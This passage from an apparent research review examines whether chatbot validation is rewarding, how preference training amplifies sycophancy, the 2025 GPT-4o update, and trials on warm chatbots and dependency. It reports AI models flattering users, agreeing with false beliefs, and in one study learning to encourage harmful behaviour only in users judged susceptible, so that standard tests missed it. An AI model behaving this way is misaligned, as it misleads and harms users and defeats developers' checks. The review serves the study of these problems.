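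People's beliefs about the machine may also matter. Volunteers rated AICA-2 as slightly more conscious than ChatGPT, and its verdicts produced a larger early brain response, associated with attention. The gap was wider in people who thought the two systems differed more in consciousness (r = −0.43, negative because this brain wave has a negative voltage). The researchers had not planned this analysis. The study is good evidence that the source of a verdict changes how people process it, but EEG of this kind doesn't measure activity in the ventral striatum, so the study provides no evidence either way about the reward system.

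### The claim that AI empathy activates reward regions

Some popular accounts say there is already brain evidence that empathy from a machine is rewarding. In a Psychotherapy Networker article, the therapist Rob Fisher writes that fMRI studies have shown that empathy "even from an AI agent" activates areas for social bonding and reward, including the ventral striatum. He names no such study, and he developed the empathetic chatbot that the article recommends.

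The experiment closest to AI validation is Morelli's, in which replies that expressed understanding activated the ventral striatum. But the volunteers believed that other students had chosen the replies. Whether replies from an AI would have the same effect still needs to be tested.

Two recent studies of AI partners don't show whether a machine's approval is rewarding. Hedrih (2026), in *Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings*, describes a study by Siyu Jin and colleagues of 42 female students who had boyfriends. The researchers recorded the women's brain activity while they remembered their boyfriends and attractive virtual characters they had talked to. Remembering highly interactive characters produced patterns similar to those for real romantic love, in regions associated with complex thought, control of emotion and social understanding. Hedrih mentions no result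 for the reward system, and remembering a character is different from receiving its approval.

Jiaqi Yin's study of encouragement recorded brain activity during feedback from a chatbot. But it used near-infrared light, which reaches only the outer layer of the brain, so it could not measure activity in the deeper striatum.

Researchers have interpreted both higher and lower activity in the supramarginal gyrus as evidence of social engagement with a chatbot. The region was more active in Yin's encouraged students, which Petrova reports as a sign that they were processing social and emotional cues. It was less active when Jin's volunteers remembered the more interactive characters, and the explanation given was that the boundary between self and machine had blurred. Either account could be right, but the two studies show how freely researchers can interpret such results.

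A simple direct test would be to repeat Morelli's experiment with understanding, neutral and unsympathetic replies, tell volunteers truthfully that an AI had written some of them, and compare activity in the ventral striatum. The review *From robots to chatbots* notes that language models now respond quickly and accurately enough for brain recordings during conversation. Metzgar has the right kind of set-up, but the planned analyses concern brain regions involved in thinking about other minds.

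### How strongly the premise holds

The evidence that a machine's approval is rewarding is strongest for what people feel. Warm words from a known chatbot make people feel closer to it and more as if they belong, and an AI's verdict can be about as pleasant as a person's. Approval is less rewarding when it is labelled as coming from an AI, but people may exaggerate the difference when they fill in a questionnaire. Peters and colleagues cite a long-standing finding that people treat computers as social partners while saying that it would be inappropriate to do so. Someone who feels comforted by a program may therefore be reluctant to admit it.

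The behavioural evidence is reasonable but mixed. Praise from machines can improve effort and learning, yet people will wait for a human reply, and some users try to turn the compliments off. These findings are compatible, because a person may prefer a friend's approval to a chatbot's and still respond to the chatbot's when the friend isn't there.

No study has tested whether approval activates the reward system when people know it comes from a machine. Behavior can still show whether they find such approval rewarding, because researchers can measure whether people enjoy it, work for it or learn from it. A more serious limitation is that most of these experiments lasted only minutes or hours. Over months, users could discount a machine's approval less as the chatbot becomes familiar, or more as its compliments start to repeat.

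## How language models come to give validation

Chatbots flatter people often enough that some users write standing instructions to stop it. The argument's third premise is that training on people's approval favours models that flatter.

### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, preference training, people read a prompt with two possible answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a separate program, the reward model, to give each answer a score. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people should be to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

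The language model then writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the reward model scores answers in place of the raters, developers can train on far more answers than people could read. Its scores also reflect any slant in the raters' choices.

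OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version of this procedure for ChatGPT. The company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose Anna tells a chatbot about the quarrel with her brother, and the model can answer in two ways. One answer tells her she was right to call him selfish. The other tells her that her anger makes sense but that she shouldn't have said it in front of his children. The answers are equally clear and equally long, and raters choose the affirming one 55% of the time. The most widely used kind of reward model converts that percentage into a gap between the two scores:

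score gap = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.2

Training raises the language model's average score but penalises it for moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the consequences of this trade-off. They use a number, β, for how hard the training pushes towards high scores. When two answers differ only in the way described, their formulas reduce to:

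new odds of affirming = old odds × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^β

If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, the result is as follows.

| Strength of training (β) | Odds of the affirming answer | How often the model affirms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 20 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model affirms exactly as often as the raters would like. With stronger training it affirms far more often, because the algorithm maximizes the score rather than matching the raters' proportions. Similarly, a café that can serve only one hot drink will serve tea to everyone if 55% of its customers prefer tea.

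The raters in this example pick the answer they like slightly better, and the engineers train the model to write answers that people like. None of them wants a model that flatters. The model doesn't need information about dopamine or the striatum to learn flattery. If raters enjoy being agreed with, that pleasure affects which answers they choose, and the training uses only those choices.

By the same arithmetic, training can also reduce flattery. If the candid answer is more useful and raters prefer it 55% of the time, training at β = 10 leaves the model affirming only 12% of the time. The result also depends on how often the model affirmed before training. A model that affirms Anna in 1% of its answers before training will do so in about 7% afterwards, even if raters prefer affirmation.

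A few strong dislikes can also outweigh many mild preferences. In a hypothetical set of ten pairs of answers, 55% of raters prefer the affirming answer in nine pairs, but only 5% do in the tenth, because it is grotesquely flattering. The nine mild preferences add up to a score gap of 1.8 in favour of affirming, but the tenth pair contributes 2.9 against it, so on average the reward model would favour candour.

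Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

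They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the large minority of prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and more truthful on the rest. These questions all had a correct answer that a reward model could score highly. Anna's quarrel has no such answer, so the finding may not carry over to personal advice.

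### What raters prefer

The best-known evidence about raters comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, examined 15,000 comparisons from a set of human preferences that the company had used in training. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices.

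Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win, other things being equal, and matching was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in Anna's example is realistic. Raters also tended to favour truthful answers.

The same study found that the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction for 95% of a set of common misconceptions. That figure overstates the problem, because the corrections gave no explanation, while each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, though for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

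Training with this reward model made Claude 2 more inclined to praise writing that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a related model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before this stage of its training, so preference training can't be the only source of sycophancy.

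Researchers at Meta have since found a narrower effect in more data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how validating each answer was, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, in three sets of human comparisons. One of the sets was HH-RLHF, the source of the comparisons that Sharma and colleagues studied.

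| Data set | Who chose | Preferred answer was more validating | Equally validating | Less validating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the prompt | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rightly call this preference weak, but Anna's example shows that training can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Their better argument against the premise is that the preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. But they note that a model could still learn to associate agreement with reward in general from cases where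 agreeing was correct.

The figures closest to Anna's case concern moral and interpersonal claims that the graders judged invalid. On Chatbot Arena, the more validating answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In HH-RLHF it won 3.4 points more often than it lost, and in Community Alignment it lost 2.3 points more often than it won. So whether people prefer unwarranted validation seems to depend heavily on which people are asked and how.

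Shapira and colleagues have a conjecture that would explain part of this. They expect the bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. Anna is more likely than a stranger to prefer the answer that takes her side. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, fits the conjecture. But the three data sets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to raters, so comparing them does not test the conjecture.

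Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Developers often have a language model grade answers against written criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values that might lead such a grader to reward agreement. They found 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. A small model trained for 1,000 steps on criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played them down. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The experiment shows that a developer can make a model more sycophantic by rewarding kindness, though the effect here was modest.

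### Training on the users themselves

Paid raters usually judge conversations that have nothing to do with them, but developers can also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free from users judging their own conversations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what might happen if developers trained directly on these user ratings.

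In one study, a chatbot was trained on ratings from simulated users, which were played by language models. In one setting, users described a temptation such as returning to drugs. Some users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. The others were independent and gave good ratings to sound advice. After several rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the first group and gave the second group sensible advice. This happened even when only 2% of the users were susceptible.

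The result follows from the same arithmetic as Anna's example, except that here the conversation can indicate which users reward encouragement. When it does, the model gets the highest average score by encouraging only those users. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change after the training, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible. A test made up of general questions is unlikely to catch behaviour that appears only with particular people.

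No real users took part, and the researchers decided in advance that susceptible users would reward harmful encouragement. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify such users, if they exist and their messages reveal their susceptibility, but it doesn't estimate how many there are. Williams and colleagues also used small models from 2024, although they found similar behaviour in several of them.

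Some 2026 evidence bears on whether models adapt their agreement to the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a question from an invented person, with or without a profile of that person just before it. The profile alone increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without any retraining on the person's ratings. A conversation with a different invented person also increased inappropriate agreement, so the models were not simply matching their answers to the individual. Both results suggest that remembering users may make a chatbot agree with them more, though neither shows that models pick out vulnerable people.

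### The cost of a warm manner

A developer might also make a model more sycophantic by training it to sound kind, without using anyone's ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had the chatbots' answers in 1,617 real conversations rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten answers and compared them with the original models on questions about medicine, general knowledge and conspiracy theories.

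The peer-reviewed paper *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

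Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained some of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth, rather than extra training in itself, caused the damage. The title of the 2026 version uses the more cautious "can reduce" in place of the preprint's "makes".

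Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They trained three models on nearly ten times as many conversations and included a version trained on the chatbots' original answers, which had no particular tone. That version often lost at least as much accuracy as the warm one. They attribute the loss to the mismatch between the casual conversations used in training and the test questions.

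Their own results still leave some role for warmth. In a further experiment, using training material that matched the tests removed most of the damage. But the uniformly warm version of every model did worse than a version whose tone varied with the subject on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Their comparison provides little evidence about sycophancy itself, because the models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time before any extra training and had little room to get worse.

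The two control conditions also differ. Cold rewriting may have protected accuracy by making answers more direct, while the original chatbot answers may have been poor examples to copy. Warmth probably does lower accuracy somewhat, but the size of the drop is less certain than the average of 7.4 points suggests, and developers may be able to avoid much of it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model had been trained partly on users' approval. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the update had a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

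OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, called the updated model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account three days later, OpenAI was franker about the effects, saying that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering people.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

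The checks before release did not stop it. The automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI released the update because of these results. The trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These reflect much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, so a model that had become better at winning approval could be expected to pass.

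This is the most direct real-world evidence for the premise, but it isn't an experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. Its account contains evidence against the strongest form of the premise, too. ChatGPT had been through preference training for years, and OpenAI says its main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy. Training on approval made the model obviously sycophantic only when the balance between the reward signals shifted.

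OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. So many users protested, some describing the loss of a companion, that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The protests show that a company can lose goodwill by taking away a personality that users like, even if most users have moved on. They don't prove that people missed being flattered, because the April update had been gone for months and people may have missed a familiar style of writing.

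### The commercial motive and the developers' case

Training can produce flattery without anyone intending it, but some companies do intend to keep people talking. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing user engagement. The team trained reward models on annotators' judgements of which replies were more engaging, and tested others that predicted users' behaviour, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

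Seven of the eight models released after the launch in July 2024 increased engagement in week-long trials. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. The models also got better at following instructions, which they did in 85% of cases, up from 59%, so people may have stayed because the characters played their parts better. The report shows that a large company succeeded in training chatbots to increase engagement, but not that validation caused the increase.

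Developers have a commercial reason to limit flattery, but it is weakened because users can approve of an answer long before they discover its harm. A programmer who gets praise instead of a correction may switch to another product, and a chatbot that endorses every plan is useless for testing one. OpenAI reversed its update within days, although early users had liked it, and has since promised to check for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. But Anna may give an approving answer a thumbs-up at once and take months to find that the advice has damaged her relationship with her brother, and she may never blame the chatbot.

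AI companies have also reported progress, mostly on their own tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said the model gave sycophantic replies to less than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score in training to discourage such replies. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, released that August. One Claude model had conducted the test conversations and another had graded them.

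These figures aren't comparable, because each laboratory chose its own prompts and its own definition. The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. On the older forced-choice test that Shi and colleagues used, a small Llama model from Meta gave the sycophantic answer about 96% of the time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results are better evidence that each company's models improved on the behaviour it measured than that the models are now candid with someone like Anna. A test without a user's profile would miss the 7-point increase that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they added one.

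## How approval brings people back: learning, wanting and liking

A thumbs-up records what Anna thought of one reply, but not why she opens the chatbot again the next evening or whether she will still enjoy it in a month. She might return because she has learned to expect a kind reply, because seeing the app gives her an urge to open it, or because she likes the conversations. These reasons usually occur together, but validation becomes more worrying if she keeps returning while enjoying the conversations less and less.

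### What each compliment teaches

Schultz's prediction error matters because it changes what people expect next time. The simplest learning rule has two lines:

error = reward − expectation

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × error

The learning rate is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far one experience moves the expectation. Suppose a chatbot praises Anna every time she writes to it, each compliment is worth 1 to her, and her learning rate is 0.2. She expects nothing at first, so the first compliment gives an error of 1 and raises her expectation to 0.2. The second gives an error of 0.8, because she already expected 0.2.

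| Compliment | Expectation beforehand | Error | Expectation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2nd | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3rd | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 4th | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 10th | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 20th | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Each error is 80% of the one before, so constant validation soon loses its power to surprise.

Now suppose a friend praises Anna half the time. Her expectation keeps moving around 0.5. If it is at 0.5, a compliment gives an error of 0.5 and raises it to 0.6. If he then says nothing kind, the error is −0.6 and her expectation falls to 0.48. The good and bad surprises cancel out in the long run, but each compliment still exceeds her expectation by about 0.5, however long she has known him.

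By the twentieth compliment, Anna expects a reward of almost 1 whenever she opens the chatbot, compared with about 0.5 from her friend. If she chooses by expected reward, she will choose the chatbot, even though its praise no longer surprises her. The rule also predicts a large disappointment if the praise suddenly stops, because the error would then be close to −1. The protests when OpenAI removed GPT-4o fit this prediction but don't confirm it.

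The example fixes the value of a compliment at 1, which is probably an important simplification. The tenth "great question" may be worth less to Anna as well as being less surprising, because by then she has worked out that every question gets the same praise.

### Learning from likes

Social media platforms record what people post, when they post it and how many likes it gets. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) used such records to test whether people learn from likes. They analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on three forums, one each for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

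Their model comes from research on how fast animals press a lever. A rat that gets more food per press works faster, because it misses more food whenever it pauses. Similarly, someone who usually gets 100 likes misses more by waiting a day to post than someone who gets five. The model weighs this loss against the effort of taking and uploading pictures, which counts for more when posts follow each other quickly. After each post, the model compares the likes with what the person had come to expect, allows for the effort and the likes missed by waiting, and uses the resulting error to adjust how long the person waits before posting again.

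In the alternative model, each person posts at a steady average pace, whatever the response. The learning model fit about 70% of the Instagram users better. When the estimated rate of reward was high, their posts came about 18% closer together than when it was low, a difference of roughly eight hours. On the three forums the difference ranged from 8% to 18%.

Records like these can't show that likes cause people to post faster, because someone on holiday may post more often and also take pictures that people like better. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. The likes seemed to come from other participants, but the researchers set them at 0 to 9 per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce (p = 0.013). So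 likes do affect behaviour, but only modestly, since more than tripling the average number changed the pace by about a tenth.

People with more Instagram followers responded less to likes in the experiment, and in the Instagram data each additional like seemed to matter less to them. They may have become used to approval, which would fit the learning rule, or people who gain many followers may be different from the start. Lindström and colleagues also note that people post for other reasons, such as self-expression, and that their data don't show whether heavy use is harmful or addictive.

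In 2016, Lauren Sherman and colleagues studied how the brain responds to likes. According to the review *The Developing Brain in the Digital Era*, they scanned 34 people aged 13 to 18 who were looking at 148 photos in an imitation of Instagram. Forty of the photos came from the participant's own account. Participants believed that the likes beside each photo came from earlier participants, but the researchers had made up the numbers. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* reports that the nucleus accumbens on both sides of the brain was more active when teenagers saw their own photos with many likes than with few. That analysis covered 32 teenagers, and a later paper found a similar pattern in 26 university students.

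A number alone, without words or faces, was enough to produce this response. But the finding concerns the moment when approval arrives, so we can't tell from it whether the teenagers with the strongest responses went on to post more or enjoyed the approval.

### When wanting grows and liking doesn't

The learning rule explains why people return to a reward they expect to be good, but not why someone would pursue a reward more and more without enjoying it more, as people with addictions often do. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an explanation in 1993 and defended it against its critics in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024).

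According to their theory, repeated use of a drug, with breaks between doses, can make the dopamine system of a vulnerable person react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. This sensitisation can last for years after the person stops. Since dopamine produces wanting and not liking, the drug's cues make the person want it more, even though it becomes no more pleasant. The wanting comes in bursts, when the person passes a street corner they associate with the drug or vividly imagines taking it. This would explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended.

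Wanting can grow even when liking doesn't fall. Robinson and Berridge cite a study that followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45% of patients who take them may experience strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or internet use. Because the urges appear after treatment begins, they are better evidence that dopamine causes wanting than a brain scan of someone who is already addicted.

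Wanting in this sense can also be unconscious. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they kept choosing the cocaine.

Theories disagree about why people return to a drug. Opponent-process theory holds that each pleasure sets off an unpleasant reaction that grows with repetition, until people take the drug mainly to escape distress. Robinson and Berridge object that people often relapse when they feel no distress. Habit theories hold that a familiar situation triggers the behaviour automatically, as the cinema did for the popcorn eaters. Any of these processes could bring Anna back to a chatbot. A notification might give her an urge to open it, she might feel lonely whenever a conversation ends, or she might write to it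 in bed out of habit.

Robinson and Berridge designed their theory for drugs, but they now think some people become sensitised to gambling, food or sex without taking drugs. Unpredictable rewards may encourage this. Rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that always does. If people are similar, unpredictable likes should produce stronger wanting than a chatbot that praises everything. But a chatbot's replies can still be unpredictable in other ways, such as whether they address what was really bothering the user.

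### A month of conversations with a warm or cold chatbot

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to see whether a chatbot can separate wanting from liking. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this for a month in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied relationship-seeking AI, which behaves as if it wants and values a bond with the user. It jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and reveals more about itself over time.

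The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta that represents the conversation internally as long lists of numbers as it writes. They trained a "steering vector", a fixed set of numbers that makes replies warmer and more personal when added to these lists and colder and more formal when subtracted. They used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. This gave them finer control than written instructions. In simulated tests, the steered model hardly changed its manner when asked to, whereas models that had only been told how to behave changed considerably.

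The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. People talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of those who started reached the end. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

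The main comparison is between people whose chatbot had a positive strength ("warm" below) and those whose chatbot had a negative one ("cold"). All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold, in points | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 on average | Gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap stayed stable |
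| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 on average | Fell in all groups, faster with more warmth |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 on average | Rose in all groups, faster with more warmth |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 at the end | Adjusted for answers at the start |

People growing tired of the warm chatbot accounts for only about half of the fall from 11 points to 4. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session. If both trends continued in a straight line, the cold versions would catch up after about eleven more sessions, but the trends may not continue.

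This matters for preference training because raters usually judge a single conversation. They are like users in their first session, when warmth has its largest advantage. A developer who relies on their ratings will therefore overestimate how much users value warmth after a month.

People's sadness about parting from the chatbot at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Sadness rose faster with warmer versions, with a difference of about 1.2 points a week between the coldest and the warmest (p = 0.045). People also felt less understood by the chatbot over time, by 1.7 points a week.

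Kirk and colleagues also wanted evidence that didn't depend on ratings. At the end of the study, people could leave at once or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took time and earned them nothing extra. About 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as in the group that had a single session. But overall, people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because people with the coldest version also said goodbye quite often.

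### The 23% who wanted it more and liked it less

Averages can hide people whose wanting and liking moved in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues estimated a separate trend in each for every person. They used how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot as their measure of liking, and how sad people were each week that the conversations had ended as their measure of wanting.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
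|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

In the month-long trial, 23.0% of participants showed what the researchers call signals of dependency: their wanting rose while their liking fell. That figure includes people who used the cold versions, so it isn't the share of people whom a warm chatbot made dependent.

The 23.0% is also lower than the 28% expected by chance if wanting and liking were unrelated, given that wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41% (0.68 × 0.41). For most people, then, the two moved together. The classification also counts even slight rises and falls, so some of the 23.0% may have changed very little.

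Roughly 25% of people who had a warm chatbot fell into the dependency group, compared with 21% of those who had a cold one. That is about one extra case for every 23 people. Discussing personal matters instead of policy had an effect of the same size. Having both a warm chatbot and personal conversations, compared with having neither, led to one extra case for every 11 people.

These tests were one-tailed. Doubling the p-values to make them two-tailed gives 0.05 for warmth alone, right at the usual threshold, and 0.004 for warmth combined with personal conversation, well below it. Anna talks to a friendly chatbot about her family, so her case matches the combination, which has the stronger evidence.

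### No benefit to health, and a peak at moderate warmth

Growing attachment to the chatbot would be less troubling if it made people's lives better, since people also miss friends who are good for them. But over the month, warmth had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or on loneliness and social connection. The result for emotional health is fairly precise. On a combined measure, the difference between warm and cold was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a large benefit or a large harm is unlikely.

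People felt 2.5 points better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, a small difference that shrank over the weeks. Those who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the policy group was better off and the personal group was no worse off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations may have replaced something more useful without doing direct harm.

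People found moderate warmth most appealing. Ratings of engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also had a language model grade 100 chatbots released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28.

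Commercial models were therefore moving towards the point of greatest appeal but had not reached it. A developer who kept adding warmth would eventually put users off, which limits the trend somewhat. But attachment and appeal peak at the same level of warmth, so users would start complaining about excessive friendliness only after their attachment had peaked.

### Whether sadness at parting is wanting

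The random assignment makes this trial good evidence that warmth increases sadness at parting and the stated wish for AI companionship. It is less clear that this sadness is "wanting", because it was measured with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense need not involve a conscious goal, as *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* notes. The cocaine users who kept pressing the button would have scored low on a questionnaire about wanting. Sadness can also occur without wanting, as when someone is sad that a holiday is over but feels no urge to book another.

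Fading pleasure and growing distress at the end of each week fit opponent-process theory at least as well. In that theory, people return to relieve distress, a motive that Robinson and Berridge regard as neither necessary nor sufficient for addiction. Kirk and colleagues made no brain measurements, so they can't tell whether anyone's dopamine system had become sensitised. A better behavioural test would be whether people opened the chatbot when they didn't have to. The researchers paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, so their daily return is weak evidence of how much they wanted to use the chatbot.

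The evidence that repeated exposure is the cause is also incomplete. After a month of conversations, people who had talked with warm versions were more likely to want AI companionship, while a single session with a warm version had no significant effect a month later. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or to many, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Relationship-seeking is also broader than validation. The steering vector changed humour, claims of emotion and self-disclosure all at once. It also raised sycophancy on standard tests from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a wider range than participants encountered in the trial. Agreement may therefore have contributed to people's attachment, but researchers can't tell from the trial how much. To find out, they would have to compare a warm chatbot that often disagrees with an equally warm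 one that rarely does.

### Heavy use and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI report another four-week trial, in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They found no significant effect of any of these conditions on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

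People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse on these outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The researchers randomised the kind of conversation but not the amount, so heavier use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Tomova's finding that ten hours alone makes people crave company is a reason to expect the second. Something else could also cause both loneliness and heavier use, such as losing a job, which leaves a person with fewer colleagues and more free time.

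These explanations can all be partly true. Suppose Anna writes to the chatbot because she has fallen out with her brother, and then feels less need to call him. Her loneliness led her to the chatbot, and using it is now prolonging that loneliness. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to change how much people use a chatbot, for example by asking a random half of heavy users to cut down for a month, and see whether their loneliness changes. The trials by Fang's and Kirk's teams varied the chatbot's manner and the topic instead, and neither found that these affected loneliness over four weeks. That makes it less likely that a warm manner alone isolates people quickly, but it doesn't show what several hours of use a day would do over a year.

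### Who seems most susceptible

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who trusted the chatbot more and found it more attractive as a companion became more dependent on it and reported more problematic use. This is a correlation, and trust may result from dependence as well as cause it.

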